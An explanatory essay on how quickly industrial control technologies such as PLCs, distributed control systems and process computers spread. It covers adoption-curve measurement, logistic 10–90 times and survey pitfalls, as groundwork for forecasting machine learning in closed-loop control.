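# How fast earlier control technologies spread, and whether they can forecast machine learning in closed-loop control

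## Control loops, the five technologies and how adoption speed is measured

Automatic control keeps a physical quantity, such as the temperature of a furnace or the pitch of an aircraft, near a target value without a person making adjustments. For much of the twentieth century, pneumatic instruments, wired relays and mechanical linkages did this work. Around 1960, digital computers began to take it over in factories, process plants, utilities and aircraft, largely through five technologies: programmable logic controllers, distributed control systems, supervisory control and data acquisition, fly-by-wire and model predictive control.

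Machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer, is now a candidate for the same work. Its adoption curve is unfinished, so forecasters estimate how long it will take to go from scattered installations to ordinary practice by looking at how long older technologies took. Those times vary widely. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, cite two classic samples of industrial innovations in which the climb from 10% to 90% adoption took from 2 years, for the tin can in American brewing, to 52 years, for electric hygrometers in British weaving. Some of that variation is real, but two people can also get very different speeds for the same technology, depending on what they count, what they divide it by and which starting date they choose.

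### A control loop and the layers around it

A water tank supplies a factory. Water leaves at whatever rate the factory draws it and enters through a valve. A sensor measures the level, and a controller subtracts the measurement from the target, or setpoint, say 2 metres, to get the error. The controller converts the error into a valve position, and a motor moves the valve. This cycle repeats every few seconds for as long as the tank is in service. The measurement, the controller's decision rule and the actuator (the device that makes the adjustment, here the motor) together form a control loop.

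The usual decision rule is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Smith, in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, a survey from 1970, writes it as

m(t) = Kc [ e(t) + (1/Ti) ∫ e dt + Td de/dt ] + mR

where m is the valve position, e is the error, Kc, Ti and Td are constants that an engineer adjusts, and mR is the position from which the controller started. Suppose the gain Kc is 50 points of valve opening per metre of error. A level 0.2 metres too low then opens the valve by an extra 10 points. If the factory starts drawing more water for good, and the valve needs 20 more points to keep up, the proportional term alone can hold it there only while the level sits 0.4 metres below target. The integral term closes that gap, because it keeps growing as long as any error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the level is moving, which lets the valve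 ease off before the level overshoots. It is also hard to tune, and Smith put the share of applications that do without it at well over 75%.

Loops of this kind make up regulatory control, the lowest layer, which moves valves and motors to hold setpoints. Supervisory control, the layer above, chooses the setpoints. For the tank, it might raise the target level at night, when electricity for the pumps is cheap, and lower it by day. The regulatory loop stays the same and receives a new setpoint.

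*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) sorts the layers of a typical processing plant by how often each acts: PID loops every second, a layer that keeps a whole process unit within its limits every minute, an economic optimization of the unit every hour, and an optimization of the entire plant every day. Most of the financial gain comes from the choice of setpoints. A steadier temperature is worth little in itself, but it lets the plant run closer to a limit without crossing it.

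Engineers keep protection systems separate from both layers so that one failure cannot disable control and protection together. In the tank, a float switch near the rim shuts the inlet valve whatever the controller is doing. On an electric grid, a relay opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault.

When a control computer stops, the effect on the plant depends on which layer the computer occupies. Smith, writing when plants had about ten years' experience with control computers, described two cases. If the computer only supplies setpoints, they stay at their last values and the loops below keep running. If it moves the valves directly, the valves freeze in position and the operators need another way to run the plant. Many early installations had a complete analog control system for this purpose, which cancelled the hardware saving that had first made the computer attractive. Users at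 an early workshop on direct computer control wanted the computer to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year.

A person can also be part of the cycle. In advisory mode, software for the tank might display "open the valve to 60%" and leave an operator to do it or ignore it. In closed-loop control, the system acts on the equipment itself, with no person approving each action. The two modes may use identical mathematics, and vendors may count both as installations in sales brochures.

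### The five technologies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls programmable systems that monitor or act on the physical world "operational technology", and its 2023 security guide covers most of the systems below. These systems do different jobs and replaced different things.

- A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs a machine by reading its switches and sensors and turning motors and valves on and off according to a stored program. It replaced cabinets of wired relays, whose logic an electrician could change only by rewiring them.
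- A distributed control system (DCS) is a network of digital controllers and operator screens that runs the regulatory loops of a process plant. It replaced panels of analog instruments, with roughly one instrument for each loop.
- Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) collects measurements from equipment spread over a wide area, such as substations or pumping stations, and lets staff in a control centre switch that equipment remotely. It replaced local attendants, telephone calls and trips to the site.
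- In fly-by-wire, computers turn the pilot's inputs into electrical commands to the actuators that move an aircraft's control surfaces. It replaced the cables, rods and pulleys that ran from the cockpit toward those surfaces.
- Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the process to work out the best sequence of future moves, applies the first move, then measures and calculates again. It usually sits above the PID loops, where, in Qin and Badgwell's account, a single MPC controller replaces an improvised combination of PID algorithms, signal filters and switching logic.

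The categories overlap. A SCADA system often has PLCs at its remote sites, and an MPC controller commonly sends its setpoints to a DCS, so one refinery with a pipeline can be counted under four of the five technologies. The technologies also differ in how far they close the loop. A fly-by-wire computer or a DCS loop acts without human approval, whereas in a SCADA control room a dispatcher usually looks at the readings and decides what to switch. The spread of SCADA is therefore better evidence about remote measurement and command than about closed-loop control.

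### What counts as one adoption, and when the clock starts

If a company has ten plants with a hundred loops each, and five of the plants install a new kind of controller on ten loops apiece, then half of its plants have adopted the controller but only 5% of its loops use it. Both figures are correct, but a forecast based on the share of plants will show adoption ten times as high as one based on the share of loops.

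Every measure of adoption requires choosing a unit to count. For airliners, the unit could be types, deliveries, aircraft in service or flights. Sales of control systems are easy to find in company records, but a system sold to a plant that already had one is a replacement and adds no new user. Kelley and Brooks, in *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms*, used a 1987 sample of American establishments in 21 metalworking and machinery industries and asked which had adopted programmable machine tools. Counting by establishment gives a ten-person shop the same weight as an aircraft factory. Small firms also tend to adopt later, so adopters' share of establishments will generally be lower than their share of output.

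The best-studied case is hybrid corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, tracked the spread of hybrid seed through the United States by district, and most later work on adoption curves draws on it to some extent. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, measured adoption by the acre. Almost no Iowa farmers planted their whole crop with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed was well ahead of the share of land planted with it. Industrial plants adopt control technology in much the same way when they try a new method on one unit and wait to see how it performs.

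The measured share of adopters also depends on the denominator, the population of potential users. The same installations make up a different share of refineries than of all process plants. Grubler and colleagues point out that countries adopt in sequence, and that late starters often move faster because the pioneers have already worked out the problems with the technology. Adoption therefore takes longer worldwide than in any single country.

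The choice of starting date can change the measured adoption time by decades. For hybrid corn, one could start in 1918, when breeders had the method that later seed companies used, or in the early 1930s, when substantial commercial planting began. Griliches dated the start of adoption in each district to when hybrids reached 10% of its corn acreage, which happened in 1936 in parts of Iowa and only after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. This made sense because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and in 1936 southern farmers had no hybrid worth buying. As a check, Griliches also ranked the districts by the year in which hybrids first clearly outyielded the old seed in local trials, and the two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

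Measuring from 10% adoption leaves out the slow early years, which can last longer than the rest. Grubler and colleagues report that this formative phase, from the start of regular commercial sales until 2.5% of potential users had adopted, averaged 22 years across 16 energy technologies. On a standard S-curve, a technology that takes 15 years to go from 10% to 90% takes about 20 years to go from 2.5% to 90%. Adding an average formative phase brings the total to about 42 years, compared with 15 when measured from 10%.

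The end point matters just as much. Grubler and colleagues objected that a set of "rapid" energy transitions had been measured only to a 25% share, while the historical studies they were compared with ran to 50%. On a logistic S-curve measured from 10%, stopping at 25% instead of 50% exactly halves the measured time.

### New sales and the installed base

The share of new equipment that has a technology is a flow, and the share of all equipment in service (the installed base) is a stock. A flow can change much faster than a stock. When the United States required catalytic converters, all new cars had them in under a year, but converters took 10 years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98%. In Brazil, about 90% of new cars sold in 2009 could run on either petrol or ethanol, but only 40% of registered cars could in 2010. Grubler and colleagues use both cases to argue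 against comparing one country's sales curve with another's fleet curve.

A new control technology's share of the installed base can lag far behind its share of sales, because control equipment lasts a long time. Suppose control systems serve for 25 years, plants replace one twenty-fifth of them each year, and from today every replacement is of the new kind. Even with this immediate switch in sales, the new kind takes two and a half years to reach 10% of the installed base and twenty-two and a half to reach 90%, a gap of 20 years. The gap may be shorter if the industry grows, so that new plants dilute the old stock, or if owners retrofit, which means fitting the new technology to equipment they already have. MPC is largely software that runs on top of an existing DCS, so a plant can add it without replacing equipment. Fly-by-wire generally has to come with a new aircraft. A forecaster should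 want to know early whether machine learning in a given use is more like MPC or fly-by-wire.

*Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) lists mixing cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares as a recurring error in reading such curves. The error is easy to make with old industrial records, where "40% of systems" may mean systems sold that year and the original questionnaire has been lost.

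### The logistic curve and the 10–90 time

Adoption shares usually trace an S: slow at first, quick in the middle, slow again near the top. The simplest formula with that shape is the logistic curve,

s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling (the largest share the technology ever reaches), b sets the steepness, and t0 is the date when adoption is halfway to the ceiling. The formula follows from assuming that adoption grows at the rate b·s·(1 − s/K), which is proportional both to the users who already have the technology, from whom others learn, and to the fraction of the eventual market that is still open. Griliches called K the ceiling and b the slope, and in place of t0 he used an origin, the date of 10% adoption.

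The 10–90 time is the number of years between 10% and 90% of the ceiling. Setting s equal to K/10 makes the denominator 10, so exp(−b(t − t0)) = 9 and the date is t0 − ln(9)/b. Setting s equal to 9K/10 gives t0 + ln(9)/b. The difference is 2·ln(9)/b, which is ln(81)/b, or about 4.39/b. This is consistent with Griliches's scale, on which a slope of 1.00 meant 4 years from 12% to 88%; the formula gives 4.4 years for the slightly wider range from 10% to 90%. Grubler and colleagues treat the time from 1% to 50% as the same quantity, but it is ln(99)/b, or about 4.60/b. The 5% difference is small compared with other possible errors.

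The estimated speed depends heavily on the assumed ceiling, K. In the logistic model, ln(s/(K − s)) rises by b every year, so two observations and an assumed ceiling are enough to calculate the speed. If a hypothetical technology's share rises from 20% to 40% in five years and the ceiling is 100%, ln(s/(K − s)) rises from −1.386 to −0.405, so b is 0.196 and the 10–90 time is about 22 years. With a ceiling of 50%, it rises from −0.405 to 1.386, so b is 0.358 and the 10–90 time is about 12 years.

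| Assumed ceiling | b per year | 10–90 time | Share 5 years later | Share 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.196 | 22 years | 64% | 83% |
| 80% | 0.220 | 20 years | 60% | 72% |
| 50% | 0.358 | 12 years | 48% | just under 50% |

The low ceiling makes the technology look faster, but adoption then stops at half the market, so a 10–90 time is incomplete without its ceiling. Five years on, adoption under the two higher ceilings differs by only four percentage points, which a survey of a few hundred plants could easily miss.

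### Unknown ceilings, unfinished curves and counts without denominators

Griliches could read the ceilings off the data because most districts were close to them by 1959. The ceilings were nearly 100% in the Corn Belt but only 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. He warned that a ceiling is "not unique or constant", since better seed or a better market for corn would raise it. The ceiling for a control technology can also rise while forecasters are still estimating it, because a method that is profitable on large refinery units today may become profitable on small ones once the engineering gets cheaper.

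Until adoption levels off, the ceiling has to be guessed. Far below the ceiling, logistic growth is almost exponential, so the data look nearly the same whether the ceiling is low or high. A share that goes from 1% to 2% in five years implies a 10–90 time of about 31 years with a ceiling of either 100% or 50%. At that stage, the steepness is easier to estimate than the final level, which the data barely constrain. Once the share is well up the curve, the estimated steepness also depends on the assumed ceiling (see the table).

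In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) tested how well a logistic curve fitted to early data predicts the final ceiling. He generated thousands of artificial logistic curves with a known ceiling, added noise, cut each one off early and fitted a logistic to what remained. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the typical fit put the ceiling at about 0.4 of its true value, and the bias did not disappear until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. A common alternative fits the raw shares directly. Its central estimates were less biased, but half of all its estimates fell outside the range from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. So a forecaster who fits a curve to a young technology will, more often than not, expect it to level off too soon.

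*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* offers a rule of thumb based on some 35,000 simulated fits. The uncertainty on the ceiling is less than 20%, at 90% confidence, when at least half the curve is visible and each data point is accurate to within 10%. Two or three surveys of a control technology, taken a decade apart, fall far short of these conditions.

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. They collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested forecasts made using only the early part of each record. The forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when made at 5% adoption and decades ahead. They improved because the shapes of other technologies' curves constrained the fit, so the estimated ceiling did not depend only on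 one short, noisy record. Growth in those curves also peaks before the halfway point and the second half takes longer than the first, which a symmetrical logistic misses. However, every technology in the collection completed its curve, so the accuracy applies to technologies that succeed, and a forecaster in the early years does not know whether a given technology will. Even for those that do, a factor of two around a forecast of 40% runs from 20% to 80%.

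Some technologies do not follow an S-curve closely. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* that wind and solar power in individual countries speed up only briefly, until they supply about 3% of electricity, and then grow at a roughly steady pace with bursts and lulls. When they forecast past growth from earlier data, measures based on these phases did better than fitted S-curve parameters. Tankwa's advice to treat S-curves as empirical regularities, not laws, seems right for control technologies too. The 10–90 time is still a useful common unit for comparing them, but it is a poor reason to believe that adoption will reach 90% of any assumed ceiling.

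Many records also lack a denominator. Qin and Badgwell's survey, the best-known count of MPC, lists more than 4,600 applications up to 1999, but the vendors "were free to define what constitutes an application". One vendor might report a controller that covers an entire chemical plant as a single application, and another might do the same for an engine controller that had sold in thousands of copies. Applications ranged in size from one variable to several hundred. The count also left out systems that operating companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont had installed under licence, and everything that Eastman Chemical had developed for itself. Qin and Badgwell warn against inferring market share from the totals. The totals can't be converted into an adoption share either, because there is no matching count of the places where MPC could have been used.

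Counts like this one also tend to be cumulative, since a plant that switches its controller off after two years usually stays in the vendor's total. Still, if each vendor uses the same definition in each survey, the ratio between two successive totals gives a rough growth rate, which is close to b for a technology still far below its ceiling.

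## Programmable logic controllers in factories

Unlike MPC, the PLC has a record of what share of factories used it. The US Census Bureau surveyed large samples of American factories and found that about 32% used PLCs in 1988 and about 30% in 1993, roughly two decades after General Motors bought the first one. Adoption had levelled off at a low share for a device built to replace a standard piece of factory equipment, partly because of the job the PLC did and partly because of how the Bureau counted.

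### Relay panels and the cost of a new car model

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. Current through its coil pulls a sprung metal arm, which opens or closes contacts in a separate circuit. If an electrician wires two contacts in series, current flows only when both are closed, which gives a logical AND. If the contacts are wired in parallel, current flows when either is closed, which gives an OR. With timers and enough relays, a panel can apply rules such as "start the drill if the part is clamped and the guard is shut, and withdraw it after four seconds".

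The wiring of such a panel sets the control rules. A new car model has differently shaped parts that need different operations, so electricians have to stop the line and rewire the panel. Walker (2012), in *The Programmable Logic Controller*, a doctoral thesis based on patents and interviews, cites an engineer who said the changeover could take up to two weeks. Inventors at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, wrote in a patent that factories frequently threw away the whole relay network when a part's design changed substantially. Large panels also broke down. A steelworks engineer told Walker that individual relays were reliable, but the works had so many that the systems needed extensive maintenance.

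Some partial remedies already existed. From about 1966 engineers could buy electronic logic modules, but they still had to be rewired for every change. Around 1969 some controllers took plug-in cards carrying a grid of diodes. Staff could prepare these cards in advance and swap them in minutes, but the size of the card limited the size of the program.

In 1968 General Motors sent vendors a specification for a "Standard Machine Controller", according to the trade history *Programmable Logic Controllers: The Evolution of a Disruptive Technology*. The engineering firm Bedford Associates responded with the Modicon 084 and set up a company called Modicon to make it. Bedford demonstrated the 084 to General Motors in 1969 and won the contract, according to Automation Primer's *Birth of the Programmable Controller* (2017). The 084 was a sealed box with no fan or on-off switch. Richard Morley, one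 of its designers, had imagined it working underneath a truck in Texas or Alaska.

A PLC repeatedly reads the state of every switch and sensor into memory, works through its program line by line, and sets the outputs that drive the motors and valves. A relay panel does all of its logic at once, so a PLC had to run its program quickly enough that the delay didn't affect the machine. Typical relays took 10 to 20 milliseconds to switch. Modicon's 1969 patent describes a version built around a small DEC computer that could add two numbers in 3.2 microseconds, which allowed about 3,000 additions in the 10 milliseconds the faster of these relays took to switch.

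The sensors and motors stay wired to the controller, and only the logic between them moves into memory. Changing that logic sometimes took more than typing in a new program. DEC's rival design stored the program as wires threaded through magnetic cores, so a new program required a new memory module, though the inventors expected this to cost less than a new relay network. Allen-Bradley, another early maker, used chips that a technician programmed away from the machine and then plugged in.

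### Ladder diagrams

Electricians drew relay circuits as ladders. Two vertical lines stand for the two sides of the power supply, and each rung between them holds some contacts and, at its right-hand end, the coil or motor they control. A common rung starts and stops a motor. It has a stop contact in series with a parallel pair, the start button and a contact that closes when the motor runs. The motor runs if nobody is pressing stop and either somebody is pressing start or the motor is already running, so it keeps going after the operator releases the start button.

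Modicon let the user enter this drawing directly. An engineer chose a line of the diagram with a thumbwheel on a separate programming panel and pressed buttons for the contacts, timers and counters on it. A fixed program inside the controller, which the engineer never saw, carried out the diagram's logic. The patent describes the panel as one that an "ordinary industrial engineer with no computer programming experience can use".

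According to Marshall's *Programmable Logic Controllers* (2013), the makers chose this approach because the electricians and technicians who would use the device already solved problems this way. A plant could install a PLC without hiring a programmer, and the people who had repaired the relay panel could repair the PLC that replaced it. The makers also avoided the word "computer" because most minicomputer installations of the time cost around $200,000 and gave plant managers trouble, according to Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*. Morley and his colleagues instead took the name Modicon from "modular digital controller", and other suppliers followed their example.

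The evidence that ladder diagrams sped up adoption comes from the testimony of engineers and inventors, with no comparison group. An engineer told Walker in an interview that users in Britain and North America preferred ladder diagrams, while those in mainland Europe leaned towards logic-gate symbols or short lists of instructions. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than the ladder itself. Inventors writing in 1976 complained that long sequences were hard to make out in ladder diagrams, and that technicians looked only at the few lines they needed and let the documentation fall out of date.

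Industries adopted PLCs at different times. According to Walker's interviews, British steelworks used them to run sequences from the early 1970s, while chemical companies mostly kept them for secondary jobs such as safety shutdown and remote pumping stations. The first PLCs handled only on-off signals, and chemical plants depend on continuous quantities such as temperature and flow. These accounts come from a handful of senior engineers, most of whom worked in Britain, and contain no figures on what share of each industry adopted PLCs.

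### The Census surveys of 1988 and 1993

The best source on the share of plants using programmable controllers is the Census Bureau's Survey of Manufacturing Technology. It covered plants with 20 or more employees in five industries: fabricated metals, industrial machinery, electronic and electrical equipment, transportation equipment, and instruments. The Bureau sampled 10,526 plants in 1988 and 8,336 in 1993, grouped by industry and size, and weighted the answers to represent all such plants, about 40,000 in 1988 and 43,000 in 1993. According to Dunne (1991), *Technology Usage in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, the Bureau received 9,682 reports in 1988, and only 121 plants refused. The form listed 17 technologies and defined a programmable controller as a solid-state device with programmable memory that does the work of a relay panel or of wired electronic logic.

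*The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth* (McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms, 1996) reprints the Bureau's results for both years. *Technology Diffusion in U.S. Manufacturing* (Little and Triest) adds users' answers to a question on the 1993 form about when they had adopted each technology.

| Technology | Plants using it, 1988 | Plants using it, 1993 | Plants in 1993 that dated adoption more than 5 years back |
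|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable controllers | 32.1% | 30.4% | 13.4% |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 41.4% | 46.9% | 29.6% |
| Computer-aided design | 39.0% | 58.8% | 19.4% |
| Computers controlling the factory floor | 27.3% | 26.9% | 8.6% |

The PLC's share fell by 1.7 percentage points. Gale notes in *Rural Manufacturing on the Crest of the Wave* that the Bureau drew the two samples independently, so some of the change is chance. For simple random samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, and the weighting probably makes it larger. The fall may be real, but it is small. The number of plants using PLCs rose from about 12,700 to 13,100, but the share fell because the total number of plants grew faster. PLC use over these five years is better described as flat than as declining.

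Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, are a useful comparison because they were an older technology aimed at some of the same plants. Their share was still rising, and it varied much more by industry than the PLC share did. In 1993 it ranged from 34.5% in electronics to 61.9% in industrial machinery, where metal-cutting is the core of the work. PLC use was between 29.0% and 30.7% in all five industries. One would expect such similar rates for a general-purpose device, but no industry in the survey was close to universal use of PLCs. Computer-aided design gained 20 percentage points over the same five years, so the survey could detect fast growth.

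Dunne breaks down use by plant size for six of the 17 technologies, but not for PLCs. Use of the two technologies most similar to PLCs rose steeply with size. In 1988 numerically controlled tools were in 34% of sampled plants with fewer than 100 employees, 53% of those with 100 to 499 and 74% of larger ones. For computers on the factory floor, the figures were 21%, 44% and 70%. Dunne found that the likelihood of use increased with size for all 17 technologies, so PLC use in large plants was probably far above the published average of 32%, and perhaps near 70% if it followed the pattern for factory computers. The average is low because 71% of the plants in the 1993 population had fewer than 100 employees.

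### Plants that misremembered when they started

The last column of the table conflicts with the first. In 1993, only 13.4% of plants said they had adopted PLCs more than five years earlier (before about 1988), but in 1988, 32.1% of plants had reported using them.

About 12,700 plants used PLCs in 1988, but in 1993 only about 5,800 said they had had them at least that long. If everyone remembered correctly, some 6,900 users had shut down or given up PLCs within five years, while about 6,600 other plants took them up. Some turnover of this kind did happen. McGuckin and colleagues followed about 1,700 plants that answered both the 1988 and 1993 surveys and found that the average plant made about four changes, adding or dropping technologies, for a net gain of half a technology.

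Abandonment is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Use of computer-aided design was growing quickly, and few plants can have been giving it up, yet the share recalling early adoption is also only half the share measured in 1988. The same shortfall appears for all four technologies in the table. McGuckin and colleagues partly attribute such inconsistencies to "telescoping", the habit of remembering an event as more recent than it was.

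An adoption curve drawn from the remembered dates would be badly wrong. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 13.4% in 1988 and 30.4% in 1993 has a 10–90 time of about 21 years and reaches 78% of plants by 2003. The two direct measurements show no growth from 1988 to 1993. Telescoping moves the start of the curve later and makes its recent part steeper, so a forecaster who relies on a single survey that asks "when did you adopt?" will tend to conclude that the technology is in the middle of its take-off. Asking about present use, in the same words, several years apart avoids the problem.

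That leaves three usable data points for PLC adoption in these industries: zero before 1969, 32.1% in 1988 and 30.4% in 1993. Nobody recorded when adoption passed 10% of its final level.

### Was a third of plants the ceiling?

If the ceiling for PLC adoption was about 32%, adoption had passed 90% of that ceiling by 1988 and took less than 19 years to rise from 10% to 90% of it. If the ceiling was much higher, adoption had stalled partway, and the 10–90 time cannot be calculated yet.

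Many plants may have had no use for a PLC. A small shop with a few hand-operated machines, for example, has no relay panel to replace. The 1988 form let plants answer that a technology was inappropriate to their production process. Dunne found that leaving out such plants cut the samples by 20% to 40%, depending on the technology, but he does not give the figure for PLCs. If it fell in that range, the 32.1% of all plants that had adopted PLCs would be 40% to 54% of the plants that saw a possible use, and a large share of that group would still not have adopted them after 19 years. Some plants that called PLCs inappropriate in 1988 could also find a use for them later.

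Replacement by other computers could also have held down PLC use. Little and Triest suggest that some plants were swapping PLCs for systems that send designs directly from the drafting computer to the machine. Use of design files to control machines did rise, from 16.9% of plants to 25.6%, and PLC use fell most in electronics, from 38.0% to 30.7%. But the use of computers to control the factory floor did not rise, so there is little evidence here of a general move from PLCs to ordinary computers.

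The Census survey may also have undercounted plants with PLCs. Walker calls the PLC a "hidden technology", little known outside the engineers who work with it. Machine builders fitted PLCs inside the equipment they sold, and one told him that his company had standardized on a single make for 15 years. A manager who bought such a machine could own a PLC without knowing it and leave the box on the Census form blank. The survey also overstates how widely plants used PLCs, since it counted a plant trying out one controller the same as a plant that ran every line with them.

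The trade history's statement that PLCs were "rapidly replacing" relays by 1975 can be true alongside this, because it concerns control panels, which can change quickly in the plants that buy new ones while most plants buy none. The survey also excluded steel, food and chemicals, and all plants with fewer than 20 employees. According to Gale, the five industries it covered accounted for 45% of manufacturing employment in metropolitan areas in 1992 and 30% elsewhere.

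Later sales figures show that PLCs did not go into decline after the 1993 plateau. Walker cites a Datamonitor market report that put PLCs at 47.5% of a world control-system market of about $10.5 billion in 2010. This figure cannot be used to extend the Census curve, because it is a share of spending and many of the buyers were outside manufacturing. Walker lists more than 450 PLCs in the Channel Tunnel, more than 200 in the baggage system of one Heathrow terminal, and others on fairground rides and the locks of the Panama Canal.

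## From process computers to distributed control systems

Chemical plants and refineries have to hold hundreds of continuous quantities steady, which the first PLCs could not do. The plants moved this work to digital equipment in two waves. From 1959, some connected one central computer to a whole process unit, but analog instruments still controlled most loops. Those instruments were replaced in the second wave, which began in 1975 when manufacturers started selling distributed control systems that divided the loops among many small processors. The measured speed of adoption therefore depends heavily on whether one counts from 1959 or 1975.

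### One computer, many loops

Analog control panels grew very long because they had an instrument for nearly every loop. *Direct digital control at the threshold* (Kloch and Schoeffler, 1964) shows a 96-foot panel at an Ohio refinery. Until the late 1950s, the controllers behind such panels ran on compressed air, which was safe near explosive gases and, as Smith notes, much more reliable than vacuum-tube electronics.

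The first computer to control an industrial process began operating at a Texaco plant in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 1959, according to *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002). It read 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Nine outputs changed the setpoints of analog controllers, which is called supervisory control. The other five moved the reactor's feed valves directly, without an analog controller, which engineers called direct digital control.

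Supervisory control suited plants whose best setpoints kept changing. At Monsanto's ammonia plant in Luling, Louisiana, gas compressors limited production, and their capacity varied with the air temperature and their mechanical condition. According to Laspe's *On Stream Computers*, operators made the larger changes in throughput a few times a shift at best. The computer worked out how much gas the compressors could take and adjusted the flow every eight minutes. Laspe, whose employer made the computer, reported steadier temperatures and gas compositions but gave no profit figure. Such projects also needed a mathematical model of the plant, which according to Smith typically took several engineers a year or more to build.

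In direct digital control, the computer does the arithmetic of every PID controller in turn. It samples a measurement, calculates how far to move the valve, sends the command and goes on to the next loop. Without the derivative term, Smith's version of the calculation is

Δm = Kc (e_n − e_(n−1)) + (Kc T / Ti) e_n

where Δm is the change in valve position, e_n is the present error, e_(n−1) is the error at the previous sample, and T is the time between samples. For the water tank described earlier, let Kc be 50 points of valve opening per metre, Ti 100 seconds and T one second. If the level was 0.20 metres too low a second ago and is 0.18 metres too low now, the first term is −1 and the second is +0.09, so the computer closes the valve by 0.91 points. For each loop it has to remember only a setpoint, the last error and a few constants. Kloch and Schoeffler put the load for a plant of about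 200 loops at roughly 150 samples a second, well within the reach of computers in 1964.

Two companies tried this on working plants in 1962. Monsanto ran ten loops on a distillation column in Texas City for three months, and the loops responded at least as well as they had under analog controllers. In November, Imperial Chemical Industries began using a Ferranti computer to control 98 loops at a soda ash works in Fleetwood, England. Bennett says the Fleetwood system ran for three years, but the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Argus 200 process control computer*, dates it from 1962 to 1969.

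### Why the savings disappeared

One computer was supposed to cost less than the many analog controllers it replaced. After the Texas City trial, engineers estimated a saving of $500 to $1,000 per loop on a 200-loop system. *Interface Requirements, Transducers, and Computers for On-Line Systems* (Williams, 1969), presented at the congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, reported that computer control instead cost about $250 more per loop than analog control, because plants were also buying standby analog controllers and other backup devices.

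Plants had good reason to want the backup, because a failed central computer stops every loop, while a failed analog controller stops only one. According to Williams, the computers then on sale failed every 2,000 to 4,000 hours on average, or about two to four times a year in a plant that never shuts down. At one failure every 3,000 hours, technicians had to find and repair each fault in about an hour and a half to meet the users' target of 99.95% availability.

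Williams proposed using a second computer as the backup. If two machines are each available 99.95% of the time and fail independently, both are down together for only about eight seconds a year. However, each machine has to reach 99.95% on its own, and a programming error in both could stop them together. International Paper later used this design for its mill in Mansfield, Louisiana, which opened in 1981 with redundant computers and no manual backup, so if the computers stopped, the mill stopped. According to *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (Richardson, 2011), the company's engineers had to write their own operating system because no vendor sold an equivalent.

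Few companies had staff who could do that. Williams reported a major shortage of qualified programmers and said early installations were invariably late. *Process Computers and Chemical Engineering Education* (Stout and Hiestand, 1968) described a typical project team as two chemical engineers, an electrical engineer, a systems engineer and a programmer. A process engineer could not install a computer as easily as an electrician could install a PLC.

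By 1970 engineers had largely stopped citing cheaper hardware as a reason to adopt direct digital control. Smith wrote that direct digital control had to pay for itself through control methods that were difficult with analog equipment, such as correcting for a disturbance before it reached the product or running a reactor through a different recipe for each batch. The value of these methods varied from plant to plant, whereas almost every plant would have wanted a cheaper control panel.

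### Counts from the first wave

Trade magazines and engineers counted process computers from the start, but they did not all count the same thing. Laspe collected three early totals, and Bennett gives one for 1965.

| Date | What was counted | Total | In chemicals and petroleum |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | Closed-loop installations, running or due by early 1962 | 35 | Nearly half |
| September 1961 | Process control computers in use | 63 | 20 |
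| May 1962 | Process control computers sold | 159 | 43 |
| 1965 | Digital computers in industrial control | Over 1,000 | Not given |

The total more than quadrupled from March 1961 to May 1962, but much of that increase comes from a change in definition. A computer sold in May 1962 might not start work for a year, and it might never close a loop. Several machines in Laspe's own list of chemical and petroleum installations were loggers, which only record measurements.

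Even so, growth was fast. The increase from 159 to just over 1,000 in about three years implies a rate of about 0.6 a year, which corresponds to a 10–90 time of about 7 years for a technology still far below its ceiling. Process computers were still a small part of computing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966) cites an estimate of about 25,000 digital computers of all kinds in mid-1965.

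The trend did not continue at that pace, at least in oil refining, one of the first industries to buy process computers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Change and its Labor Impact in Five Energy Industries* (1979), using a 1977 industry directory, reported that about a quarter of American refineries had digital computers, 18 years after Port Arthur. Those refineries had more than two-thirds of the country's capacity, and were therefore at least six times as large, on average, as the refineries without computers. A forecaster would have called the technology a minority practice if counting refineries, but the norm if measuring capacity.

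Both figures overstate how common closed-loop control was. The bureau found that refinery computers most commonly worked in advisory mode, monitoring the measurements and notifying the operator when something needed changing. Closed-loop control was becoming more common in the newest installations. Williams wrote that most process computers across industry were still supervisory in 1969.

New plants adopted process computers sooner than old ones. In *Status of process control computers in the chemical industry*, Hix (1970), an engineer at Union Carbide, wrote that companies were designing many new chemical plants with a digital computer as an integral part, and that the petroleum industry was progressing at a similar pace. He estimated that process computers had raised efficiency by 1% to 2% and productivity by 10% to 20% in petrochemicals. But a plant designed with a computer could still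 have a full set of analog controllers.

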